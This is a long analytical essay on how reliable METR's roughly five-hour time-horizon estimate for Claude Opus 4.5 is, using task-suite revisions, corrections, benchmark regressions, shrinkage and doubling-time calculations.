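All five horizons rose, and OpenAI's two models gained more than Anthropic's three. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Five models are too few to show that the new tasks favour OpenAI, but the uneven changes confirm that errors from the choice of tasks only partly cancel when METR compares two models.

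Opus 4.5 was released 110 days after GPT-5. Its time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite but only 1.5 times on the new one. The new suite's results imply that the record horizon was doubling about every 190 days, close to the long-run rate of once every seven months.

The larger suite supported the five-hour figure better than it supported the size of the jump over earlier models. Opus 4.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shrank, from 2.4 times to 1.65 times, when METR reran both models on the old tasks. METR did not add GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the previous record holder, to TH1.1 until February, so the January figures don't show how Opus 4.5's lead over it changed. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had gained 55%, as GPT-5 did, its horizon would have been 268 minutes and Opus 4.5's lead would have fallen from 67% to 19%.

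Correcting errors in task lengths could further reduce Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5. If METR's suggested reduction of about 30% for the strongest models applied in full to Opus 4.5 and not at all to GPT-5, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 224 minutes and GPT-5's would be 214. The right reduction for Opus 4.5 is probably smaller, because its horizon was further below the suite's longest tasks than its successors' horizons were.

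### Corrections in both directions

In March 2026, METR removed the penalty that had made its success curves too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so Opus 4.5's corrected horizon on TH1.1 should be between 256 and 320 minutes.

The correction to GPT-5.2, which had a similar horizon, suggests that Opus 4.5's corrected value is near the middle of that range. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* gives GPT-5.2's horizon before the correction as 394 minutes. Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6 implies that it was about six hours afterward, roughly a tenth lower. A similar reduction would put Opus 4.5 at about 290 minutes, almost exactly what METR announced in December. The match would be a coincidence, because the larger suite raised the estimate and the correction lowered it again.

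In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its task lengths. This made models' horizons 28–47% longer, which would raise Opus 4.5's from 290 minutes to about six to seven hours.

This would roughly cancel METR's suggested 30% reduction for errors in task lengths, since 0.7 × 1.28 ≈ 0.90 and 0.7 × 1.47 ≈ 1.03. The two adjustments come from separate analyses and both are uncertain, so their product is not a new estimate. But the upward adjustment weakens the case for a figure well below five hours, which rested on corrections that nearly all lowered the horizon.

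ErnestScribbler also found that the confidence intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty about human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would have a much larger effect, multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

### Predictions from other benchmarks

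Another way to check the estimate is to predict it from Opus 4.5's scores on other benchmarks. If the model had merely been lucky on METR's tasks, it would not necessarily have been lucky on others.

In February 2026, one forecaster built a model to predict METR's results before METR published them. The forecaster started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, and added four recent benchmarks. The final version used ten benchmarks, all testing difficult reasoning or tool use. The forecaster then fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of METR's time horizon to this ability score for eight models released in 2025.

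The line fitted Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 very well, and earlier models fairly well. If anything, Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than their ability scores predicted, while several of OpenAI's had longer ones. So Opus 4.5's horizon does not look inflated relative to its scores elsewhere.

However, Opus 4.5 was one of the eight models used to fit the line, so this was not a real prediction. The forecaster also gave the most capable models up to twice the weight of the least capable. If the eight models were evenly spaced in ability, an error in the horizon of either of the top two would pull the line towards it by roughly 28–47% of the error. A horizon that was 50% too long would still stand out somewhat, but less than it should.

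The next models were a fairer test. The first version of the regression predicted a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3-Codex, mostly because of Opus 4.6's high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The forecaster distrusted this prediction because companies tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 instead. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed an average of 7.9 hours in a poll. METR's estimate was longer than both guesses.

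Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding them changed the apparent difficulty of two benchmarks, and the regression now ranked GPT-5.3-Codex slightly above Opus 4.6, the opposite of what METR found. Because adding one model can reverse the regression's ranking, it cannot confirm Opus 4.5's horizon to within an hour or two. Its good fit is still some evidence that the estimate is not off by a factor of several.

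The choice of tasks affects the estimated time horizon even when different benchmarks rank the models in the same order. For example, time horizons based on another coding benchmark, WeirdML, had been doubling about every five months but were almost four times as long as METR's.

### The models that followed

Later models did not fall back towards the old trend, which suggests that Opus 4.5 was not an outlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, and its horizon on TH1.1 was 23% longer. Two companies had independently trained models with horizons of five to seven hours, which makes it much less likely that Opus 4.5's result was a fluke.

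The next table compares METR's TH1.1 estimates with a projection that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and doubles every 212 days, the long-run rate in Kwa and colleagues' original paper. All the estimates predate the March correction.

| Model | Release | Estimate (minutes) | Projection (minutes) | Estimate ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 71 | 1.7 |
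| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 103 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 146 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 394 | 155 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 870 | 186 | 4.7 |

On this suite, the record was about twice the projection by August 2025, and Opus 4.5 stayed at roughly that ratio. The exact ratios depend on Claude 3.7 Sonnet being a fair starting point. If its estimated horizon were 30% too low, every ratio would be about 43% too high (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), but GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would still be above the projection by about the same factor.

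Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in difficulty between two and 30 minutes, but this does not explain the pattern either, because every horizon in the table is longer than 30 minutes.

Opus 4.6 looks much more like an outlier than Opus 4.5, though less so when the public tasks are left out. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and the March correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the public tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is 2.3 times the projection, a ratio close to those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

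Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems. On average, Opus 4.5 passed 25% of its attempts at them, while Opus 4.6 passed about 97%. On the problem with scrambled embeddings, Opus 4.5 passed half its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed all of them.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 was especially good at optimization tasks in general, so its successes on the public tasks were probably genuine. But its estimate was less robust than Opus 4.5's because it depended more on those tasks. Opus 4.5's estimate, like most models', depended little on them.

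People who compared only two models could easily be misled. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated that time horizons had doubled in 49 days between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and concluded that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in long autonomous work. The corrected horizons give a doubling time of about 56 days. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays at six hours and Opus 4.6's is the 7 hours 11 minutes from the private tasks, the doubling time is more than 200 days.

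In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure literally, because there were few long tasks and their lengths were more often guesses. But she thought her January forecasts for software engineering, made when Opus 4.5 held the record, already looked much too conservative. These measurement problems are a good reason to distrust the size of each jump, but they do not explain why successive models kept getting longer horizons.

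The later estimates share many of the weaknesses of the Opus 4.5 estimate. METR gave the models the same few long tasks, whose lengths were mostly guesses, and fitted the same kind of curve. If those guesses were too long, they inflated all the newest models' horizons. The results for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.5 was not unusually lucky compared with other models, but much weaker evidence that five hours was the right length.

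### The 16-hour limit

METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its chart in April 2026. On 8 May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is nearly four times the horizon projected for that day from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite, in which no task takes a person more than 30 hours. On a success curve with a slope of 0.585, calculated from METR's December figures for Opus 4.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 51%. METR would have to detect that difference of ten percentage points from a handful of tasks, even though one model's horizon was twice the other's.

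Opus 4.5's estimate and its whole TH1.1 interval were well below this 16-hour limit. After the correction, the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was about 66 hours, four times the limit. METR therefore measured Opus 4.5 just before the task suite became too easy for the best models, although Opus 4.5's December interval had already extended past 16 hours.

### METR's newer tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

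*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gave a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they allow a rough check of the Opus 4.5 estimate against METR's newer results.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about 9.3 months after Opus 4.5 came out. If a working week is 40 hours and Astra was on the trend line, the trend implies a horizon in late November 2025 of

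40 / 2^(9.3/3.6) ≈ 6.7 hours

If "about a working week" means anything from 30 to 50 hours, the calculation gives 5 to 8.3 hours. METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5, about five hours, is at the bottom of that range, so it is hard to argue that the estimate was several times too high unless the newer tasks have the same bias towards long estimated times.

In January, before Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra forecast the record time horizon for the end of 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, she calculated that the long-run trend would lead to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put the 80th percentile at about 40. GPT-6 Astra apparently reached about 40 hours months before the end of the year. If Opus 4.5's horizon had been greatly overestimated, a forecast based on it would more likely have been too high than too low.

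Evidence from outside METR's task suite also suggests that progress sped up around the time of Opus 4.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. This finding used the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than time horizons. Opus 4.5 came out about a month into the faster period. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

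Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. On that reading, Opus 4.5 was an ordinary step in an already fast trend.

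## How much should this one estimate have changed beliefs about the trend?

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is a single measurement. It is reasonable evidence of how long a task the model can complete half the time, but poor evidence of how quickly the best models' time horizons double. A doubling time is a rate, and estimating a rate takes precise measurements or a long gap between them.

Rough calculations show the size of both effects. They use round numbers chosen for illustration, so other reasonable inputs would give somewhat different answers.

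### Seven months or four?

Suppose that in December 2025 someone was undecided between two trends, one doubling every seven months (212 days) and one doubling every four months (122 days). OpenAI's o3 is a convenient starting point. METR had measured it on the same suite, and it came out 222 days before Opus 4.5. From o3's 94 minutes, the two trends predict

94 × 2^(222/212) ≈ 194 minutes

94 × 2^(222/122) ≈ 332 minutes

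METR's estimate of 289 minutes lies between the two, closer to the second. How much that matters depends on the measurement error. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.62 in the logarithm of the horizon. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a given estimate is proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), where s is the standard error and d is ln(estimate/prediction). Dividing the probability under the fast trend by the probability under the slow one gives the likelihood ratio:

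e^((d_slow² − d_fast²)/2s²) = e^((0.397² − 0.138²)/(2 × 0.62²)) ≈ 1.2

The result was only 1.2 times as probable under the four-month trend as under the slower one. Someone who had given each trend a 50% chance should have raised the faster one's chance to about 55%.

An estimate of exactly 332 minutes would not have distinguished the two trends much better, since the likelihood ratio would still have been only about 1.5. After 222 days, the trends' predictions differed by a factor of 1.7, and the measurement was too imprecise to separate them. With the same measurement error, the trends would have had to diverge for about 17 months before their predictions differed by two standard errors.

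METR's January 2026 figures, from the larger suite, have a smaller error but do not favour the faster trend at all.

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3's horizon (minutes) | 94 | 121 |
| Prediction, seven-month doubling | 194 | 250 |
| Prediction, four-month doubling | 332 | 427 |
| Estimate for Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
| Standard error of its logarithm | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood ratio, fast trend to slow | 1.2 | 0.9 |

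A likelihood ratio of 0.9 would lower the probability of the faster trend from 50% to about 48%. The direction of the update therefore depends on which suite METR used, but the update is tiny either way.

The calculation treats o3's horizon as exact, ignores the errors the two models share because they attempted the same tasks, replaces a lopsided interval with a symmetrical one, and assumes that every model falls exactly on the trend. The next table corrects these simplifications one at a time for TH1.0.

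| Change to the calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Include o3's own error, independent of Opus 4.5's | 1.15 |
| Include o3's error, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two | 1.42 |
| Use a smaller error below the estimate and a larger one above it | 1.35 |
| Let models scatter around the trend by 0.35 in ln(horizon) | 1.15 |

None of these changes makes the estimate strong evidence.

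The starting point matters more. Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gives a ratio of about 2 on TH1.0 and nearly 9 on TH1.1. (Including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own error lowers the second figure to below 4.) This is a good reason to believe in the faster trend, but most of it predates Opus 4.5. On TH1.1, o3 had twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon after only 51 days, when even a four-month doubling time would have produced an increase of about a third. Anyone following METR's results had months to take that jump into account before Opus 4.5 arrived, so updating on it again would be double counting.

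The trend could also take more than two shapes. METR says it fits an exponential because that curve matched the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. But the later LessWrong reanalysis found that newer data do not settle the shape of the trend, and one noisy point could not have settled it either.

### A best guess for the model

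The measurement deserves more weight in judging the model's own ability, but not all the weight. Before METR tested Opus 4.5, the seven-month trend predicted a time horizon of 194 minutes. The best guess after the test lies between that prediction and METR's estimate. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy measurement towards the expected value.

How far to pull depends on how much models really vary. Let τ be the standard deviation of true horizons around the trend, in ln(horizon), and s the measurement error. The weight on the measurement is then

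w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

and the best guess is

prediction^(1−w) × estimate^w

If τ is 0.35, a typical model is about 40% above the trend or 30% below it. The measurement then gets a weight of 0.35²/(0.35² + 0.62²) ≈ 0.24, and the best guess is 194^0.76 × 289^0.24 ≈ 214 minutes. If τ is 0.7, models typically differ from the trend by a factor of two, and the best guess is 243 minutes.

| | τ = 0.35 | τ = 0.7 |
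|---|---|---|
| Weight on the measurement | 24% | 56% |
| Best guess, starting from the seven-month trend | 214 minutes | 243 minutes |
| Best guess, starting from the four-month trend | 321 minutes | 307 minutes |

The smaller value of τ fits METR's data better. METR's record-setting models since 2023 scatter around a straight-line fit by about 0.32, and some of that scatter is measurement noise. The larger value makes sense for someone who also doubts the trend's prediction.

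The second and third rows show that the two beliefs are linked. Someone already confident in the four-month trend should have thought METR's estimate slightly too low, while someone confident in the seven-month trend should have thought it at least 45 minutes too high. Someone evenly split between the trends would have ended up with an estimate of around four and a half hours, close to METR's.

Opus 4.5 and o3 were tested on the same task suite, so some of the error cancels when the prediction is based on o3. With a correlation of 0.73, the best guess on the seven-month trend rises from 214 to about 226 minutes. None of these guesses is precise. Even if the seven-month trend were exactly right and τ were 0.35, the 95% range around 214 minutes would be about 2 to 6.5 hours.

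The January figures are more precise, so on the seven-month trend with τ at 0.35, the weight on the measurement rises to 47% and the best guess to about 281 minutes. It was right to shrink the December estimate toward the trend, but the result was provisional.

### Why a record is more likely to be too high

A model can set a record because it is better than its predecessors or because measurement error happened to favour it, and often both are true. The highest of several noisy estimates is therefore too high on average.

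Suppose two models have the same true horizon and METR measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.3 in ln(horizon). The expected value of the larger error is 0.3/√π ≈ 0.17, so the higher estimate is typically about 18% too long. With five equally good models, the highest estimate is typically about 42% too long. Only the unshared part of the error counts here, because errors that all the models share, such as those from an unusually easy task suite, don't affect which model ranks first.

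In METR's January data, 17 of the 33 models with TH1.0 estimates set a time-horizon record when they came out, and METR fits its trend line to those 17. If every record were too high by the same percentage, the line would be too high but have the right slope. But METR's errors have grown as models approached the task suite's ceiling, so the newest records are probably inflated more than the old ones, which would make the line slightly too steep.

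The errors in METR's task lengths also push estimates up at the top of the range, as do successes on long tasks that are not genuine. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online guide to METR's work, METR reported in May 2026 that reviewers had judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. That report covered a period after Opus 4.5's release, so the percentage may not apply to Opus 4.5.

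A reader who has already combined the estimate with the trend's prediction should not lower it further because it was a record. Combining the two already allows for a lucky result, because the prediction reflects what models of that date could plausibly do. Correcting for the fact that it was a record matters for people who take each new record at face value, as most readers of METR's chart do.

### Was the model ahead of schedule on other benchmarks?

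In December 2025, a LessWrong commenter tried another way to judge whether the estimate was too high. The commenter reasoned that if Opus 4.5 was such a large advance, it should also have beaten the trend on other tests.

The commenter took the schedule from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet line. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the difference between their scores gives a rate of improvement on each measure. The commenter assumed that the larger Opus models improved at the same rate, started from Claude Opus 4, and calculated when an Opus model would reach Opus 4.5's score.

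| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the schedule |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing bugs in real software), with a simple agent | about a week behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| Share of METR's tasks passed | 2.4 months ahead |
| 80% time horizon | about 1 month behind |
| 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |

The 50% horizon was the odd one out. If Opus 4.5 had been only as far ahead on it as on Epoch's index, its horizon would have been about 200 minutes, or 226 if it had been as far ahead as on the share of tasks passed. The commenter's own best guess was between 190 and 210 minutes, at the 15th to 20th percentile of METR's interval, and they concluded that chance could explain the difference. (Those percentiles assume a bell curve centred on the middle of the interval, at about 365 minutes. Centred on METR's estimate, the same guess would be at about the 25th to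 30th percentile.)

METR's January list of TH1.0 horizons reproduces the arithmetic. Sonnet 4 had a horizon of 75 minutes and Sonnet 4.5 had 122, 130 days later, which is one doubling every 185 days or so. At that rate, Opus 4's 86 minutes would have grown to

86 × 2^(186/185) ≈ 173 minutes

by the time Opus 4.5 came out. The actual estimate was 67% longer, which corresponds to the commenter's four and a half months.

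The schedule is the weak point because it depends on two noisy estimates four months apart. When METR reran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with its new testing software, the horizon was 164 minutes instead of 122. With that figure for Sonnet 4.5 and the others unchanged, the expected horizon for Opus 4.5 would have been about 263 minutes, and the model would have been only two weeks ahead of schedule. This calculation mixes results from two testing systems, so it is not a better estimate of the schedule. But it shows that ordinary noise in one earlier model's estimate can remove nearly all of the apparent anomaly.

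The five comparisons are also not fully independent, because three of them come from the same attempts at METR's tasks. Only SWE-bench and Epoch's index are outside evidence. Those two may not measure the same skills as METR's tasks, since a model could improve at long tasks without improving as much at short ones. The later regression on other benchmarks, which included Opus 4.5 in its fit, showed no such anomaly.

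The shrinkage calculation's estimate of 214 minutes falls within the commenter's range of 190 to 226 minutes. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods assume that an earlier doubling time of six or seven months continued. The comparison supports a modest discount on 289 minutes but does not show that the true figure was below four hours.

### The pull of the last point on a trend line

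A trend drawn through two points can be very unreliable. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the record horizon grew from 94 to 173 minutes in 217 days, a doubling time of 247 days. That was slower than the long-run trend and could easily have been taken for a slowdown. But from o3 to Opus 4.5, which came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the doubling time was 137 days. At the slower rate, the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in autumn 2029, compared with autumn 2027 at the faster rate.

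Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In a least-squares fit, changing one model's ln(horizon) by an amount δ changes the slope of the line by

δ × (x − x̄)/S

where x is the model's release date, x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared differences from that average over all the models. A model near the middle of the period has almost no effect on the slope, while the first and last models have the most. For n models released at equal intervals, an error of one doubling in the last one changes the total growth along the line by 6(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) doublings. That is 0.71 of a doubling for six models and 0.37 for 14.

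*AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that tracks the growth of AI capabilities, lists METR's TH1.0 horizons with release dates. A least-squares line through the record-setting models gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 165 days since 2023, which match METR's own figures. Without Opus 4.5, the doubling times are about 199 and 173 days.

Including Opus 4.5 shortened the estimated long-run doubling time by about three days and the more recent one by about a week. Raising its horizon from 109 minutes to 1,225, the two ends of METR's December confidence interval, only shortens the doubling time since 2023 from 179 days to 149. Replacing METR's estimate of 289 minutes with the more cautious 214 gives 169 days.

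In January, METR published doubling times for both suites, with 95% confidence intervals for the longer periods.

| Models released | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The TH1.1 figure since 2019 uses the old suite's estimates for the three oldest models, which METR did not test again.)

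The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days a few weeks after the Opus 4.5 announcement, but much of this apparent acceleration came from remeasuring models from the start of the period. On the new suite, METR lowered the horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 from 5.4 and 8.5 minutes to 3.5 and 3.6, and those changes alone would reduce the doubling time from 165 to about 145 days. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, which took off a few more days, and METR also used fewer models for the new line. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, which by the slope formula shortens the doubling time by about one day.

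METR's older and newer intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, and the newer estimate of 131 days is just inside the older interval. This overlap is limited reassurance that the estimate is stable. METR explains that the intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so the doubling time moved a long way for a partial change.

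A single estimate affects a trend more when the trend covers a shorter period. METR's trend line since 2024 on the larger task suite was probably fitted to about nine record-setting models. If they were evenly spaced over the 560 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, halving Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 97 days. Growth since 2024 would still have been much faster than the long-run trend, so the recent acceleration did not depend on this one model.

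The long-run trend is the most robust, and its most influential point is GPT-2, which is almost three times as far from the average release date as Opus 4.5. Kwa writes in his note for METR that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In the refit, those values give doubling times of 178 and 199 days. That difference is larger than the one produced by Opus 4.5's whole confidence interval, but the doubling time is still six to seven months. Kwa adds that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths that even an error in human times that grew with task length would change the long-run doubling time little. The growth rate during 2025 is more sensitive to such errors because it covers only a few doublings.

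The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but argues that the measurements are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was, in the post's view, obviously more capable, although the two models' intervals overlap substantially. The overlap makes it seem less clear than it is which model is better, but the criticism is fair for growth rates, because they depend on the size of the gap between the models as well as its direction.

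### The case for a larger update

Someone who thought in December that progress had stalled had more reason to reconsider. METR's interval constrains low values better than high ones. With the smaller error on the low side, an estimate of 289 minutes was about three times as probable under the four-month trend, and about twice as probable under the seven-month trend, as it would have been if the true record had stayed at GPT-5's 138 minutes. The January figures reduce both ratios to about 1.6 or 1.7, because GPT-5's horizon rose so much on the new suite. The lower end of the interval was therefore better evidence that growth had continued than the central estimate was of how fast.

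METR's staff had also used the model themselves when they questioned the upper end of the interval. They gave no similar warning that five hours might be far too high, which is some reason to take the central estimate seriously. But this extra information would not greatly change the evidence on the trend. Even if it had halved the measurement error without moving the estimate, the likelihood ratio for the faster trend would have been about 2.

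The best reason to believe in faster growth in December 2025 was earlier evidence. Kwa and colleagues had found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and this result held up when they changed parts of their method. They had also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for quality, and found a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspected this was too short, because the benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who knows the code and may understate how long the easier problems take an outsider.

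Later models had continued the pattern. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, an article from a nonprofit that demonstrates AI capabilities to the public, found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had each reached their horizons one to three months ahead of the predicted curve. If each model had an independent 50% chance of being ahead, all four would be ahead one time in 16. But the results were not independent, because METR used the same task suite for all four and one early acceleration would put every later model ahead. Even so, the article described a consistent lead before METR had measured Opus 4.5.

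A person who had found this evidence convincing might reasonably have given the four-month trend odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Multiplying those odds by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Being fairly confident of faster growth after the Opus 4.5 result was therefore sensible only for someone who had been nearly as confident before it.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post written after the January update, argues for a much larger change of view. It estimates that horizons were by then doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold under the old trend. This estimate averages two doubling times, which the post gives as four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and three months for models from 2025 alone. These look like METR's figures since 2023 and since 2024, with the start dates moved a year later. As a check, the post notes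 that Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

Epoch's index is the more persuasive part of the argument because it does not depend on METR's few long tasks. But the change it shows began well over a year before Opus 4.5, so it supports the faster trend without making this model's estimate more informative. The post's author also expected the fast growth to be temporary. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and the author thought they probably could not keep doing so for much more than a year.

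One reader of the post objected that the 80% horizon had improved quickly until o3 and then returned to its earlier, slower rate, while the 50% horizon kept climbing. The two had previously moved together, and a friend of another commenter took the divergence as a sign that measurement noise had raised the recent 50% estimates. Another reply linked to a comment from METR's staff that seemed to agree. The objection has some merit, but success on long tasks can push the 80% horizon down. This makes the flat 80% horizon weak evidence against faster growth, and the high 50% horizon is weak evidence of faster growth for the same reason.

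Newer data have hardly changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023. Metavert, reading METR's data file in October 2026, gives 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. In January, before several later models were added, the estimate was 131 days and Opus 4.5 was the last point on the trend line.

Projected from o3, the time horizon reaches one working month after about 47 months if it doubles every seven months, and after about 27 months if it doubles every four. For someone who gives the two trends equal odds, the average date is May 2028. The right-sized update, from 50% to 55% confidence in the faster trend, would bring that date forward by about a month. The revised guess for Opus 4.5's own time horizon would bring it forward by another week or two.
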